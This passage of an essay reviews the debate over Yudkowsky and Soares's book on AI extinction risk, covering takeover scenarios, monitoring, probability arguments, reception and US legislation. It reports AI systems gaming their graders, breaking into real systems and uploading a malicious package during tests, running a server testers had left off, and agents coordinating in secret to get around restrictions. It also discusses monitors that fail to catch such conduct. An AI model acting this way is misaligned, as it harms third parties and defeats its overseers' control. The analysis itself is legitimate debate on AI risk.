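This supports the premise that training can miss its target. Although the model had learned from human writing, further training shifted it away from serving people and towards pleasing whatever graded its work. That behavior is not very alien, however, since many students do the same. The run also left out safety training, so the result applies to reinforcement learning alone and not directly to released models. Safety training might remove the habit or only teach the model when to hide it.

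Kraus thinks perhaps the best reason for optimism is that AI could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI good enough to find a solution would already be too dangerous to trust. They also claim that people can't tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, which Kraus finds rather bold. The Riemann proof shows that AI can now contribute to the most difficult research. But mathematicians could accept the proof before anyone understood it because Lean checks each step, no matter who or what wrote it. No comparable program can check whether an AI will still care about people once it no longer needs them. Until one exists, the claim that people can't judge alignment proposals is stronger than Kraus allows.

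### Whether a misaligned AI would win, and whether anyone would notice

Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, Sable gets past one obstacle after another, and Kraus sees each obstacle as a place where people could have stopped it. Galvanic could have become alarmed when Sable started thinking in a language that its monitors couldn't read. Better security could have kept Sable's weights inside the company, and better security at biological laboratories might have prevented the pandemic. Cheap language models could read other AIs' messages and memories all day, looking for signs of malice. Kraus finds it least believable that intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers and that nobody suspects an AI during years of plague.

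Collier also doubts the science. The biologists she asked were extremely sceptical that an AI could do the kind of bioengineering in the story without many rounds of slow, real-world experiments. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online supplement that a superintelligence would learn all it could from existing data, design its technology to work despite the remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. That could save a lot of time, but Kraus thinks it might not be enough, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman, and Sable is no more than that for most of the story.

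One disagreement is over whether people would react in time. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity isn't good at responding to shocks, but Kraus thinks it would take another book to assess that claim. *Contra Collier on IABIED* argues that developers are already seeing a steady trickle of warning signs, but none blatant enough to make most of them change course. The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is more hopeful. It says there will be a number of opportunities to reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence, and recommends putting most of the effort into using them.

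Both sides can cite events from 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which don't include a separate incident reported by British government testers. Meta confirmed that one of its models had also entered a real company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI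 model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

Kraus complains that Galvanic does no real safety testing, and he is right that real companies do more. Here, though, the tests themselves gave the models a way out, through the kind of carelessness Yudkowsky and Soares expect from the industry. The models' persistence also resembles o1's when it started a server its testers had left off. But Sable wins by hiding, and Anthropic found no sign that these models tried to hide. The models had also been told that nothing around them was real, so their recklessness is weaker evidence of what they would do if they knew otherwise. The episode makes accidents look likelier than the critics suggest, but it gives little support to the idea of a secret campaign lasting months.

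A company can report only the concealment it finds, so an outside opinion matters. The evaluation group METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

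This is mixed evidence for Kraus's argument. Outsiders saw unpublished evidence and criticised the company openly, which never happens to Galvanic. But METR found that the monitoring he hopes would catch a real Sable was weaker than advertised. And if people are safe mainly because the models can't yet do enough harm, each gain in the models' ability makes people less safe unless safeguards improve as well. METR assessed the models of July, four months before the Riemann proof.

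### What one story can prove

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares base their forecast on the idea that almost all paths lead to the same endpoint. They don't claim that events will follow their extinction scenario.

An example with invented numbers shows when that reasoning works. Suppose there are five independent routes to extinction, each with a 30 per cent chance of occurring. The chance that none occurs is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 83 per cent. Extinction can therefore be likely even when each route to it is unlikely.

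Now suppose that all five routes need the same condition to hold, that this condition is 50 per cent likely, and that each route has its 30 per cent chance only if it does. The total falls to half of 83 per cent, or about 42 per cent. Adding more routes hardly helps:

| Number of routes | Chance of extinction if the routes are independent | Chance if all of them need a condition that is 50% likely |
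|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% |
| 5 | 83% | 42% |
| 10 | 97% | 49% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50% |

All the openings that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest assume that training leaves the AI with goals incompatible with human life, and that the AI is able to win. The hundred stories they had no room for would also assume both, so adding more paths cannot make the ending more certain than those two premises.

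They have a better reply to doubts about the plot's individual steps. *The title is reasonable* points out that at several moments Sable tries every option it has and sees which works best. If each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 11 per cent. With two independent attempts at every step, the chance rises to 96 per cent for each step and about 66 per cent for the whole sequence. But attempts to take over the world are unlikely to be independent, because the first one to fail in public would warn people and make the second harder.

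Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. For that figure to be right, the two conditions that all the routes share must together be at least 99.5 per cent likely. If they were independent and equally likely, each would have to be about 99.75 per cent likely. The evidence from 2026 doesn't come close to justifying such numbers. Højmark and colleagues found a tendency in one training run, and METR said only that Anthropic had not ruled out misalignment.

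In a passage from the supplement quoted in *The title is reasonable*, Yudkowsky and Soares also give a milder reading of the book's title. They say it doesn't express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, though a brilliant doctor might just save the friend. This reading is closer to what their critics believe. Collier wrote that she would agree with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. She objects that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to prove that no current plan can work, and she doesn't think they did.

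## How the book was received, and what the episode contributed

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a *New York Times* bestseller within weeks. It appeared on two of the lists dated 5 October 2025, and MIRI says it ranked eighth in hardcover nonfiction and seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction. Neither the publisher nor MIRI seems to have released a sales figure. Before the launch, pre-orders reportedly stood at about 5,000 copies.

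Supporters of Yudkowsky and Soares contributed a lot to the book's bestseller ranking. In *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025), MIRI told readers that pre-orders and first-week sales count together towards a bestseller list, and suggested buying a few copies as Christmas gifts. It later thanked its community and said the book might never have made the list without their help. The ranking therefore reflects both wider demand and how well MIRI organised people who already agreed with it.

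*The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Audible all put the book among their best of 2025. By June 2026 it was available in seven other languages, with German and Mandarin editions on the way, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI said it had spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book had brought in.

### Endorsements and reviews

The book drew an unusual mix of endorsers, including the actor Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and several former directors at the White House National Security Council. On the book's website, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark calls it "the most important book of the decade." Two other endorsements are weaker and could come from someone who doesn't believe the title. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI scientists, praised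 a "thought-provoking scenario", and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommended the book as a way to understand the basic case.

Newspaper and magazine reviewers disagreed widely. Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times*, found the book compelling and disturbing. He thought its claims were credible but hoped they were wrong. David Shariatmadari wrote in *The Guardian* that it was "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". Paul Wood called it important in *The Spectator*, and Kevin Canfield recommended it in the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

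In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares were earnest and "just wrong". Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* found the book extremely readable but its argument fatally flawed, and Gareth Watkins wrote in the *New Statesman* that it was not a serious book. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objected that the book made an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needed. Two of these publications had also given Yudkowsky and Soares friendlier space, with a profile of Yudkowsky in *The New York Times* and an edited excerpt from the book in *The Atlantic*.

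MIRI described journalists' reactions as often polarised, but many reviewers fell in between. Steven Levy wrote in *Wired* that his gut told him the scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but that he couldn't be sure. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The Times Literary Supplement* that things were worrying, though not nearly as worrying as the book suggests. Ian Leslie, writing in *The Observer*, enjoyed the book but remained unconvinced. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, called the plan to build superintelligence "ludicrously dangerous" but found the book maddening because it proves less than it states. Collier's verdict was similar. These reviewers usually complained that Yudkowsky and Soares were too certain, but several took the danger seriously.

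### From the book to Congress

By December 2025, several members of Congress, whom MIRI did not name, had told the institute that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up a copy at a congressional hearing.

Sherman then wrote a bill with a documented link to the book. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sherman, *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, uses the book's title to summarise the risk of catastrophe and says that Sherman developed the bill "in consultation with" Soares. Sherman accepted much of the book's warning but did not adopt the halt it calls for, and the announcement says that no future pause in AI development is likely. MIRI welcomed the bill as a sign that policymakers were starting to recognise the danger, but repeated that the world needs international coordination.

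Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont came much closer to the remedy. Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed him in person, and he released a video of the meeting. MIRI reported this in its March 2026 newsletter and said a two-minute clip had gone viral. On 30 April Sanders hosted an online forum on AI as an existential threat. On 11 May, ahead of talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, his office issued *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, which called for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

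In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly by whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, as Sable can in the book. Staff at several AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It has not become law. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders again asked for a pause and a ban, saying he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026,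 *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

The timing is consistent with the briefing having influenced the bill, but no published statement by Sanders or MIRI seems to say that it did. The 3 September announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not mention the book, Yudkowsky, Soares or the briefing. It cites AI companies' broken promises to stop if their systems became unsafe, and the summer's incidents. By Sanders's account, the most striking of these involved more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet on their own, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around their restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This is much like the way Sable's copies coordinate on customers' networks in the book, so Sanders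 had a real case to cite and little need of the fictional one.

Sanders had also heard such warnings from other people, probably before the book came out. *Bernie Sanders (I-VT) mentions AI loss of control risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an interview with the technology site Gizmodo, apparently from July 2025. Most of the interview concerns jobs and inequality, but Sanders also raises the risk of losing control of AI and says he has just spoken by phone with one of the world's leading experts. He announced the bill two weeks before the briefing he held for senators on 16 September 2026, so the briefing can't explain it. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and Tegmark, who had endorsed the book. Since Sanders heard such warnings from many people,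 it is unclear how much Yudkowsky and Soares influenced him.

### What the episode added

The episode put Yudkowsky and Soares's case before Harris's audience on the day the book went on sale in the United States. Any claim about its wider effect would be a guess, since no download figure for the episode seems to be public and nobody appears to have asked its listeners whether they bought the book or changed their minds.

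In its December appeal, MIRI names *Making Sense* among five favourite appearances, chosen for their content, along with *The Ezra Klein Show*, Hank Green, *Breaking Points* and *The World Unpacked*. MIRI says the authors' appearances have had millions of views altogether but gives no separate figures, so Harris's share is unclear.

The release-day post names the podcasts *Hard Fork* and *War Room* and the news site Semafor, but not *Making Sense*. This omission is weak evidence that the episode mattered less, since the episode came out the same day and, according to the post, many more appearances would follow in the weeks ahead. *Making Sense* is also missing from the list of media mentions on the book's website, but so are Ezra Klein and Hank Green.

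The timing is a stronger argument that the episode helped sales. The episode came out at the start of the week that counted most for the bestseller lists, and because the book had only about 5,000 pre-orders, a few thousand extra sales could have visibly changed its ranking. But the same week also brought newspaper reviews, other interviews and MIRI's appeal to its own supporters, so there is no way to tell how many sales came from Harris's listeners.

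Accounts from listeners are just as scarce. One commenter on an interview with Soares at The Bulwark, a political news site, mentions having also heard both authors with Harris. This person was evidently already seeking out interviews on the subject. Many of Harris's regular listeners may also have been familiar with it, since he had been worried about AI for years and had interviewed Yudkowsky in 2018. If so, the episode probably did more to remind people of the argument than to introduce it, though that too is a guess.

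When Soares gave a book talk at Harvard in 2026, a survey measured the audience's views on extinction risk before and after. MIRI says the talk "made waves", but its newsletter doesn't give the survey results. A survey like this measures only what people think right after a talk, but it is still better evidence of changed views than is available for the Harris episode.

### A harder interview

Nine days after the Harris episode, Soares talked to Jon Bateman, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. Bateman called the book one of the most remarkable and important in years. But in the transcript, Bateman and Soares's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), he pressed Soares on why people would lose to AI and how a worldwide halt would work, two matters that the public portion of Harris's episode barely covers.

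Bateman pointed out that early humans had no smarter rival that watched them, read their minds and could switch them off, whereas an AI trying to take over would have one. Even if the AI escaped and began hacking, making money and influencing people, he said, it would resemble a cartel or a terrorist group, and governments have police, spies and armies to deal with those. He asked why governments couldn't recover.

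Soares conceded that people might recover from some early escapes. He said that losing control becomes final at some point between today's systems and minds that think 10,000 times faster than people. He also doubted that the real world would respond competently, and told the same story Yudkowsky had told Harris, about the people who used to insist that nobody would ever connect an AI to the internet. The concession matters for the Sable story because Sable escapes long before it becomes a superintelligence, possibly at a stage when Soares thinks people could still win.

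Bateman then asked what other alignment researchers were missing, since many of them share the worry but think the problem can be solved. Soares replied that nobody would keep a bridge open with a 25 per cent chance of collapsing. That is a good argument for stopping, but it doesn't explain why the other researchers' methods would fail. He said the true odds were worse and that he would come back to the reasons, but the conversation moved on to AI executives and then to a treaty. Near the end he said only that he had no hope in alignment work, because there is no second try.

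Bateman asked why countries without leading AI companies would agree to a treaty that froze them in last place. Soares said they could still have self-driving cars, chatbots and medical AI, and that the United States could let them use its chips remotely. Bateman also asked what would happen if a nuclear-armed country such as North Korea broke the agreement. Soares listed diplomacy, monitoring and then sabotage like Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. He said force would be the last resort, and that governments should say clearly in advance that they fear a superintelligence at least as much as nuclear war. Bateman pointed out that Stuxnet had only delayed Iran's programme, and that Israel and the United States later attacked Iran anyway.

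This is the more useful of the two free recordings for somebody deciding whether to support a halt. The comparison is a little unfair to Harris, who may have pressed just as hard behind the paywall, since his show notes list ways of avoiding a catastrophe among the topics of the full conversation. Bateman did not challenge the claim that AIs are grown and not crafted. In another interview that autumn, Spencer Greenberg of Clearer Thinking brought up the evolution analogy, which is missing from the public portion of Harris's episode, but he began by restating it for Soares to confirm.

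### Harris's later episodes on AI

Harris returned to AI in his next numbered episode, *The Last Invention* (2 October 2025), which previews an eight-part podcast series by the journalists Andy Mills and Gregory Warner that includes an interview with him. He recommended sharing the series with friends and family over anything he had done on the subject himself. He said it represents both sides, which he doesn't really do because he is "so in touch with one side of it". He added that people who aren't in touch with that side seem to him fairly crazy and doctrinaire. This helps explain why, two weeks earlier, he had mostly relayed sceptics' objections without adding his own.

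The preview includes Yudkowsky saying the line that gave the book its title. In November, Soares and Connor Leahy, another campaigner against superintelligence, spent most of an episode of the series making the case for an international ban (The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers*, 2025). Harris had therefore sent his listeners to a programme that covered the book's thesis at length and also featured people who reject it.

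In 2026 Sam Harris talked to the technology ethicist Tristan Harris (no relation) for episode 469, *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*. The episode notes list the race between AI companies, executives' indifference to extinction risk, and the chances of cooperation between the United States and China. They also list *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which Yudkowsky appears, but not the book. Sam Harris was still discussing extinction, but nothing in the notes suggests that he returned to test the claim that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.
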